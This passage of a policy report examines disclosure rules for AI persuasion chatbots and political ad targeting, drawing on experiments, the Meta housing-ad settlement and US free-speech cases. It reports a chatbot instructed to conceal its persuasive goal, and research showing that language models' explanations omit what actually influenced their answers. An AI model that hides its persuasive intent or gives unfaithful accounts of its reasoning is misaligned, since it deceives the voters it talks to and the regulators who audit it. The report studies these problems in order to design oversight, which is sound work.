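A small experiment can miss a real effect, so the similar results in the first two rows do not prove that the label had none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any difference smaller than 3.7 points as negligible. After adjusting for which policy each person discussed, they estimated the difference at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within 3.7 points of zero, so the test ruled out a larger effect in either direction. The label might still have reduced persuasion by as much as two points, or about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

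Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, but they already knew they were talking with an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said they had talked with one. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The provider of a chatbot like this one could argue that it didn't need a notice under Article 50, because nearly everyone recognised it as an AI. It may be less obvious that a campaign's text messages come from an AI. A staff member wrote the first message Maria got, so she might reasonably think she is still talking with a person, and she would learn something new from a label.

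Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot might not change how much the chatbot persuades them. Boissin and colleagues (2025, cited in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) found that conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. People may still have a right to know, but a regulator who wants to limit persuasion should not expect much from the notice.

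Experiments with written messages and videos also suggest that labels may not stop AI-generated content from influencing people. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a policy message written by a language model. They told some that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. The label did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfake videos of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt.

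Labels may still be useful in settings these results don't cover. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their experiment did not include content in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post.

### What the intent disclosure changed

Adding the instructions reduced the shift in opinion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). The estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies, though the statistical model makes such agreement somewhat more likely by pulling each policy's estimate towards the overall average.

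People who saw the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that someone had tried to persuade them. They also argued back more mentally and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but did not become noticeably angrier. After the two required rounds, they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

Participants who saw the campaign's instructions also found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. A campaign therefore has a fairly strong reason to accept a rule that requires only an AI label and to resist one that requires it to disclose its instructions.

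The experiment cannot show which part of the card mattered, because the card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and the order to conceal that goal all at once. The order to conceal would make almost anyone suspicious, so a campaign that never told its chatbot to hide anything might lose much less from disclosing its instructions. Researchers could test this by leaving that order off the card for some participants and keeping the rest the same.

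It is also uncertain how well the result would carry over to real campaigns. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one set of instructions, and they chose the policies because earlier participants had proved persuadable on them. People may stop paying attention to intent disclosures after seeing many of them, as they have with cookie notices. In a real campaign, people could also close the chat after reading the card, but participants in the experiment could not do so until two rounds had passed.

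It is also unclear whether the disclosure made people better judges of the arguments. Their opinions shifted less on average, which could be because they rejected false claims or because they discounted everything the chatbot wrote. Discounting everything would also weaken accurate messages, such as a health agency chatbot's explanation of a vaccine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge this trade-off for governments that want to use such chatbots to inform people.

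The disclosure worked in the experiment partly because it was true. A real campaign would write its own disclosure, and it could publish a mild summary while giving the chatbot harsher instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and auditable, and they suggest the EU's political advertising regulation as a better model than content labels.

### An instruction does not reveal the argument

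Suppose the candidate had to show Maria an accurate disclosure card before her conversation, such as "This chatbot has been told to argue against the fuel tax, using facts and evidence." She would learn the sponsor's aim and general method, which is more than Article 50 or any of the state laws described here would require the candidate to disclose.

Her neighbour, a retired plumber, would see the same card. The chatbot might then tell Maria that night workers have to drive and tell him that the tax would make every repair more expensive. Neither could learn from the card why they got different arguments. Maria would not know whether she got hers because she mentioned night shifts, because the model had inferred her politics, or because a second model had ranked that draft above eleven others.

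The card reveals more when the sponsor has decided more in advance. If the candidate wrote "tell shift workers that they have no choice but to drive", the instruction would show that the campaign had chosen the argument and its audience. If the candidate wrote only "persuade people to oppose the fuel tax", the card would be just as truthful, but the model would make nearly all of those choices. A campaign that wanted to keep its tactics private could therefore give its chatbot a vague instruction and disclose it in full.

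## Records that would show who made each choice

A disclosure can separate the sponsor's choices from the system's only if it covers both what the sponsor told the system to do and what the system did.

### What to record about an ad

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose the full targeting settings of a political ad and the characteristics of the people it reached. They want the Federal Election Commission or another federal agency to run one database for all platforms, with a single definition of "political" and a permanent identifier for each advertiser. A reporter could then follow a campaign from Facebook to Google without matching names by hand. Their proposal builds on a technical standard by Laura Edelson and colleagues.

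*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, sets minimum standards for housing, job and credit ads. Two of them would suit political ads just as well: measuring the number of people reached instead of impressions, and giving outsiders the data they need for an independent audit.

The table below combines these proposals with the comparisons that made the paired-ad experiments informative. The combination is a synthesis, not a published standard.

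| Entry | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Eligible audience by age, gender and region | Whether the sponsor's settings or uploaded list already favoured a group |
| Reached audience by the same groups, counted in people | How far delivery departed from the eligible audience |
| Targeting settings, with firm limits listed apart from suggestions | Whom the sponsor ruled out, and whom it only proposed |
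| Objective, budget and bid | What the sponsor asked the software to find, and at what price |
| Delivery of a neutral ad to the same eligible audience | How uneven the audience would have been for almost any ad |

Suppose the fuel-tax ad can be shown to 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and 65% of the people it reaches are men. An eligible man is then 1.86 times as likely to see it as an eligible woman. Suppose also that a neutral ad encouraging people to vote, with the same settings and budget, reaches an audience that is 55% men. Men are 1.22 times as likely to see that ad, perhaps because they used Facebook more that week or because fewer shops were bidding to show them ads. Dividing 1.86 by 1.22 gives 1.52, the part of the skew specific to the fuel-tax ad.

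If n(g) is a group's share of the neutral ad's audience, the calculation is

ad-specific skew = [d(men) / d(women)] ÷ [n(men) / n(women)]

Both ads have the same eligible audience, so its make-up cancels out. A neutral ad could therefore help even when a campaign uploads a list and the platform won't reveal who is on it. Readers would still need t(g) to find out whether the list itself was mostly men.

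Like the 1.86, the 1.52 does not measure the platform's share of the blame, since the candidate chose the picture of the pickup truck.

Meta already has a system that could make such comparisons. Burtch and colleagues explain that when one version of an ad in a Meta A/B test wins an auction for a user assigned to another version, Meta withholds that ad and shows the next-best one. A campaign ad and its neutral counterpart could run this way without taking viewers from each other.

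The neutral ad would cost money, which a school board candidate may not have. A platform could instead run one neutral ad per district and objective each week, and all campaigns with broad audiences in that district could use it as a baseline. This shared baseline would not work for an uploaded list, because the people on it differ from the district as a whole.

### What to record about a generated message

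Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose binding, auditable disclosures of intent, which would cover the sponsor's instructions to a chatbot. The other entries in this table are again a synthesis.

| Entry | Example from the fuel-tax campaign |
|---|---|
| The sponsor's instructions and background material, with the date of each change | "Argue against the fuel tax, using facts and evidence", and the folder of campaign material |
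| The exact version of every model involved | The model that writes replies, and any model that ranks its drafts |
| Personal data the system received or inferred | Age and party registration from a voter file; "works nights" from a reply |
| The versions produced | Versions A and B, or every message the chatbot sent |
| The rule that assigned versions to people | "Show A to 80% of men", or "show whichever version has the higher predicted click rate" |
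| Who set that rule, and when | A named staff member, or the system |

None of the laws described earlier clearly requires the last entry. Recording who or what proposed each rule, and who approved it, would cover cases that a choice between "person" and "system" would miss, such as when a staff member approves a rule that the software proposed.

Nobody can write the assignment rule for a conversation in one line, because the model generates each reply from all of its input. The nearest substitute is a complete copy of that input and a record of the model's version, so that an investigator can rerun the conversation.

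### Versions A and B with a full record

In the earlier example, 80% of the men saw version A, about pickup trucks, and 70% of the women saw version B, about the school run. A strategist's instruction and a system that learned from clicks could both produce those totals. The record would differ in these places:

| Entry | Strategist's rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule at launch | A to 80% of men and 30% of women | Test both versions evenly, then favour the one with more predicted clicks |
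| Who set the split | A staff member | The system, after the campaign asked for clicks |
| First 200 men | About 160 saw A | 100 saw A |
| Remaining 800 men | About 640 saw A | 700 saw A |

The dated delivery counts matter because a campaign could give a false answer about who set the rule. If a strategist's 80% rule had been in force from the start, the count for the first 200 men would typically be within about six of 160, and a count of 100 would be practically impossible. A strategist could imitate a learned rule by starting with an even test and imposing the 80% split later, but the history of changes would include that edit.

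The records in the table would not show whether a strategist had planned a split that the software learned. Suppose the strategist writes A for men and B for mothers, tells the system to optimize for clicks, sets no rule about who sees which ad, and waits for the software to sort the voters. Because the system did learn the split, every entry in the table matches that of a campaign with no such plan.

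Other entries might help a little. If the strategist asked a language model for two ads, "one for men who drive trucks and one for mothers", the instructions would show the expected audiences, but no such record would exist if the strategist wrote both ads by hand. A log of who opened the campaign's reports could show that staff saw the split on the third day and left it running. That would prove they knew about the split, but not that they had planned it.

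A law could require sponsors to declare the expected audience of each version before launch, much as Article 19 of the EU's regulation requires reasons for targeting. A strategist could still write "all voters", but a memo or a former colleague could later contradict that statement. It seems more honest to add a separate category to the record, "learned by the system and seen by the sponsor", than to force such cases into one of the other two.

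### The housing settlement that measured both audiences

The closest working precedent comes from housing ads. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. According to its later announcement, *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms caused differences by sex and race between the people eligible to see housing ads and the people who saw them. Meta denied liability but settled the day the suit was filed. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

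The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's settings and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time. Suppose half the eligible people are men, but men see 55% of all the ads because they are online more. A housing ad with 65% of its impressions going to men then has a variance of 10%, not 15%.

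For each ad, Meta aims to sample 6,000 people from the eligible audience. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and home areas. The advertiser doesn't find out how the system adjusts its bids to narrow the gap.

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, next to the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

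| Measure | Ads that must meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent the firm a row of data for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each row contained a scrambled identifier, the impressions of the eligible and actual audiences by group, and the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the results, and they matched Meta's exactly.

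That match is limited evidence, because Guidehouse recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied. It had no data on individual users from the reporting period, so it tested Meta's sampling and race estimates on an invented dataset. The review was still useful, because Meta investigated the test results and found a fault that had left many samples of the eligible audience too small. In the last five weeks of 2023, about 27% of samples contained fewer people than Meta had requested, according to Guidehouse's March 2024 report. The effect was too small to change whether Meta met its targets.

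### An audit with paired ads

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested the system without Meta's help. The researchers ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on.

In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the researchers could not see the make-up of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that had the system on. Those ads would look close to that baseline almost regardless of the audience's true make-up. The more convincing evidence is that ads for such different products all ended up within 10 points of the same racial mix.

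The correction had a price. With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more.

Meta also extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover, and *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) presented this plan as further progress on fairness. When the researchers ran the hair product ad with no declaration, 60% to 65% of its audience was Black. That share was 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad, and 43% to 44% when they declared it as a housing ad. The evidence is weak because they tested one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the version with binding targets changed delivery more than the voluntary one.

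Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the last revised in December 2024. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, current to November 2025, has no entry after January 2023. The settlement bound Meta only for its term, and these records don't show whether Meta still runs the system.

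### What would carry over to politics

The measurement would also work well for political ads. Political sponsors already declare their category when they create a campaign through Meta's API, as housing advertisers do, so Meta would know which ads to measure. Recording both audiences doesn't change any bids, so it would not by itself raise prices the way the housing system did.

The correction suits political ads less well than housing ads. A family that never sees an ad for an apartment may lose the chance to live there, and the law treats unequal access by race as a harm. But showing a fuel-tax ad mostly to drivers, or a Spanish-language ad mostly to Spanish speakers, is ordinary campaigning. Under a 10% limit, a candidate with an ad about childcare would have to pay to show it to many people who don't want it.

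Facebook's leaders had a similar concern about limits on targeting. Gizmodo published part of an internal message from January 2020 by Samidh Chakrabarti, then head of the company's civic integrity team. He wrote that the leadership had decided against tighter limits because such limits would do too much "collateral damage" to get-out-the-vote campaigns. He would have preferred either more restrictions or "greater transparency into when microtargeting occurs". Transparency would leave those campaigns free to keep targeting.

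Balanced delivery could still be an option for a candidate who wants to reach everyone. In the audit of the housing system, splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's method did.

A political version would have to fix two weaknesses in the housing measure. The measure counts impressions, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have zero variance, as Ebadolahi points out. It also leaves out party, which is probably the division that matters most in an election. To include party, Meta would have to estimate its users' politics, which many would resent and EU law restricts. An auditor could instead measure party skew occasionally, using public voter files and paired ads as Ali and colleagues did, so the routine ad records would not need to include anyone's party.

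### Privacy, secrecy and volume

Publishing the make-up of a very small audience could expose the people in it. If an ad reached three people in a village and all three were women over 65, the neighbours could guess who they were. To reduce this risk, the housing system adds random noise to its estimates by race and leaves out audiences too small for the noise to protect. Guidehouse concluded that these measures did not affect whether Meta had met its targets. A public archive could likewise publish breakdowns only for audiences above a minimum size.

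Conversations are harder to protect, because Maria mentions her job, her shifts and her route to work in her messages. Removing her name would not hide her identity in a town with one hospital. A regulator could keep the transcripts, and the public could see the campaign's instructions and how many conversations contained a given promise.

Most of the proposed entries are inputs and results, such as an objective or a percentage, and don't reveal how the ranking models work. Platforms may still object that a record would reveal trade secrets. More sensitive entries could be handled as in the housing settlement, which allowed Meta to mark information as confidential so that the reviewer could share it only with the government. Platforms would object more to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues' proposal that they disclose how their algorithms control price and reach.

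Campaigns also have secrets to protect, because a rival who reads the rule for versions A and B learns which argument worked on whom. Publishing the rule after the election would protect the strategy, but voters would find out too late to use the information. A delay of a week or two seems a fairer compromise, except in the last days of a campaign, when it would also push publication past the election.

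A minority of ads account for most of what people see, which makes the volume of ads less of an obstacle to keeping full records. The researchers who audited the housing system sampled 32,867 American political ads from 2024, with about 1.3 billion impressions in total, and found that the largest 19% had 78.9% of the impressions. They used this to show that a platform could meet its targets while exempting its biggest ads. The same figures suggest that full records for the largest fifth of political ads would cover nearly four-fifths of impressions.

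A campaign could get around a size threshold by splitting one large ad into thousands of small ones, and each chatbot message reaches only one person, so the threshold would have to apply to the campaign's total. Chatbot conversations take little space to store, and the text of 20,000 of them, averaging 2,000 words each, would fit easily on a phone. Nobody could read them all, but a random sample of about 385 would be enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of voters who heard a particular promise.

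### Logs and tests instead of explanations

If a regulator asked the chatbot why it told Maria that night workers have no choice but to drive, the model would generate a new, plausible explanation from the transcript, much as an outsider would. The regulator would therefore still need the logs.

In some systems, the model that writes a message has no access to the reason that message was chosen. If it writes 12 drafts and a second model chooses one, the choice depends on scores that the first model never receives. A log of the drafts and scores would show why that draft was chosen.

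Models' explanations can also leave out things that influenced their answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions on which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. Newer models may explain themselves better, but an investigator would still need the logs to check their explanations.

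Logs show that the system had Maria's age and party when it wrote the message, but not whether either affected it. Replaying the conversation with one input changed, as described earlier, can test this. Suppose the argument about night workers appears in 140 of 200 reruns with her real details, and in 138 of 200 when her party is switched. Her party probably made little difference. If the count drops to 60 when her remark about night shifts is removed, the remark was the main cause.

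Such tests work only while the exact model still exists. AI companies retire old versions, sometimes within a year or two, so a requirement to keep records for seven years would also need a rule about keeping the model available to investigators. A campaign that has downloaded a model can easily keep a copy.

### American free-speech law

The main American ruling on laws of this kind is *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019). After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required larger websites that sold political ads to publish who had bought each ad and for how much, and to keep records for state inspectors. Several newspapers sued, and a federal appeals court ruled that both requirements probably violated the newspapers' right to free speech.

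The judges objected that Maryland had placed the burden on the websites that carried political ads rather than on the campaigns that bought them. A site that earns little from such ads can avoid the burden by refusing them, so a law meant to inform voters could reduce political speech. But the court limited its ruling to the newspapers and did not decide whether a state could impose similar duties on social media companies.

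Later decisions have been mixed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), another federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as protected expression, at least when the platform applies its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, which are closer to ad auctions. In Washington State, an appeals court upheld a penalty against Meta for failing to hand over records about political ads.

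A record of numbers and settings probably has a better chance than one that requires a platform to defend its judgements. "65% of the people reached were men" is a fact, whereas a definition of hate speech is partly an opinion. Lawmakers could also reduce the risk by exempting news sites and placing more of the duty on sponsors. However, only the platform knows the make-up of the eligible audience, so sponsors can't report it.

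### When platforms leave the market

The Maryland judges worried that platforms would refuse political ads, and this has since happened elsewhere. Facebook and Google announced that they would stop selling state political ads in Washington, and Meta and Google left the EU market. A demanding record requirement could lead platforms to stop selling political ads in more places. The best protection is to ask mainly for data that platforms already calculate. Meta kept selling housing ads while it measured both audiences for each one, so the measurement alone was evidently not enough to make it stop. But housing ads may be worth more to Meta than political ads, which would make it less willing to accept a similar rule for political ads.

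Companies that sell persuasive texting to campaigns, such as Convos, could not give up politics as easily as Meta can, because it is a large part of their business. The entries for generated messages may therefore be easier to enforce than those for ads, at least against firms that campaigns hire. A campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no supplier that could withdraw, but also none that could keep an independent log.

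### Who would see the record

A public archive lets anyone, including a rival candidate or a voter who has seen a strange ad, check a claim. It is a suitable place to publish the make-up of both audiences, the objective, the neutral comparison and the sponsor's instructions, but not transcripts, uploaded lists or anything else that could identify people.

Regulators and approved researchers can work with more sensitive material, but the company often controls the terms. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues decided against using Facebook's dataset for researchers, partly because the company had not assured them that they could publish freely. The housing settlement handled this better by letting Guidehouse ask for more information than Meta had offered and having a court decide if they disagreed. But Guidehouse did not run test ads, the method the outside audit used to find the higher costs. A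 regulator's reviewer should be able to request more information and run test ads.

Voters can also give researchers copies of the ads they see. In 2020 the Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. Gizmodo reports that Facebook threatened the team with "enforcement action" and in the summer of 2021 shut down the researchers' personal accounts, calling their work "unauthorised data scraping". Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not bar this kind of public-interest research.

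Data donated by volunteers has gaps even when a platform allows the donation. The volunteers are unlikely to resemble the electorate, and their copies of ads can't show who was eligible for an ad but never saw it. The copies can show that two people received different versions of an ad, a difference that may not appear in a single archive entry.

Text messages are much easier to donate. Maria has the whole conversation on her phone and can give it to a reporter without an extension or anyone's permission. If the campaign's log is complete, her messages will be in it word for word. A few hundred voters who sent in their conversations could therefore test whether the firm had handed over everything, which a regulator with only the firm's own files could not do.
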